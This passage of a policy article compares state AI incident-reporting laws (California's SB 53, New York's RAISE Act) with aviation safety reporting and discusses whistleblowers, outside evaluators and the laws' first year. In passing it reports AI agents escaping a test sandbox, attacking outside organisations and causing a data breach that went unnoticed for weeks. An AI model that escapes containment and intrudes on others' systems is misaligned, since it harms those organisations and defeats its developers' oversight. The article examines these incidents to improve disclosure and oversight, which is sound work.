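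The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then started a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began receiving the reports instead. Its staff remove identifying details and publish many of the accounts in a public, searchable database. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

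The state AI laws keep reports confidential, as the aviation system does, but leave out much of what makes that system useful to outsiders. NASA publishes descriptions of incidents so that other airlines can learn from them, while California and New York require only totals to be published. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, also conducts public investigations of crashes, and the American AI laws create no equivalent.

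The aviation system would be difficult to copy exactly. A pilot can remain anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, and a detailed account of a novel incident might identify the company even without naming it. Companies must also consider investors and competitors, so a promise not to fine them might not make them candid. Arnold and Llerena still think states could let companies anonymise and combine some reports, to avoid punishing those that look hardest for problems. They also suggest that companies file a short notice at first and a fuller account once they have dealt with the emergency.

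Confidential reports can lead to repairs, as they did in the nuclear establishment. But they can't meet Birkland's condition that policy makers and the public learn of an event at almost the same time. California's officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, much as defence officials told a congressional committee about Goldsboro. Legislators who received one would know about the danger, but nobody outside government could press them to act.

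Public discussion can improve the technical investigation too. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts and employees of rival companies quickly asked useful questions about the Hugging Face attack, such as how secure the sandbox had been and whether the company had seen earlier warnings. They could ask these questions only because both companies had published something about the attack.

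### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees who think their company is hiding a dangerous incident can sometimes report it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about their complaint.

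These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover contractors, whom an earlier version protected, or disclosures to journalists. The employee's concern must also be about a catastrophic risk or a violation. An engineer who reported the harmless March test might have no protection under these provisions, because the company had no duty to report it. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer if the test had broken some other rule.

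The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, and negotiators also left out a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState adds that Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, and that the compromise kept only a few of New York's own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Unlike either state's law, European whistleblower rules can protect someone who goes public, for example when officials have failed to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger.

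Outside evaluators can get information out of a company without the need for a whistleblower. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use evaluators and, when they release a model, to summarise how far evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to hire any. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had included annual third-party audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

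Evaluators depend on the developer's permission. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood researchers to an 18-day period and kept its own handling of the incident outside their review, according to Mission Local. The researchers still published important findings that a confidential report to the state would have kept from the public. But a company with more to hide could decline to invite anyone. An audit requirement would help only if it gave auditors access to the relevant records and the right to publish.

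### The rules in their first year

SB 53's most visible early test concerned a company's published safety framework rather than an incident report. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without the safeguards in its own framework. The accusation does not establish a violation, but the group could make it only because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. Outsiders are not allowed to see incident reports, so they cannot check them against what happened.

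According to Mission Local, the law also did not require companies to report the other unauthorised intrusions that came to light over the summer. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's scope, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is reasonable, since the office would learn little from many reports of stolen passwords, but it is a weaker defence for leaving out an attack by hundreds of agents that had escaped from a test.

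KQED points out that California companies must disclose when someone has hacked them and taken certain data, but no similar law requires an AI developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking. As a result, nobody outside the companies knows how often models have escaped during testing.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would address a gap in the law, because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. The quoted wording would not clearly cover an incident like the one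 in March, in which the model stayed inside the developer's own network.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws, and says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It is still hard to tell how much evidence the law has produced. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first yearly totals, due from January 2027, may not settle the question, because a total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that companies failed to report it.
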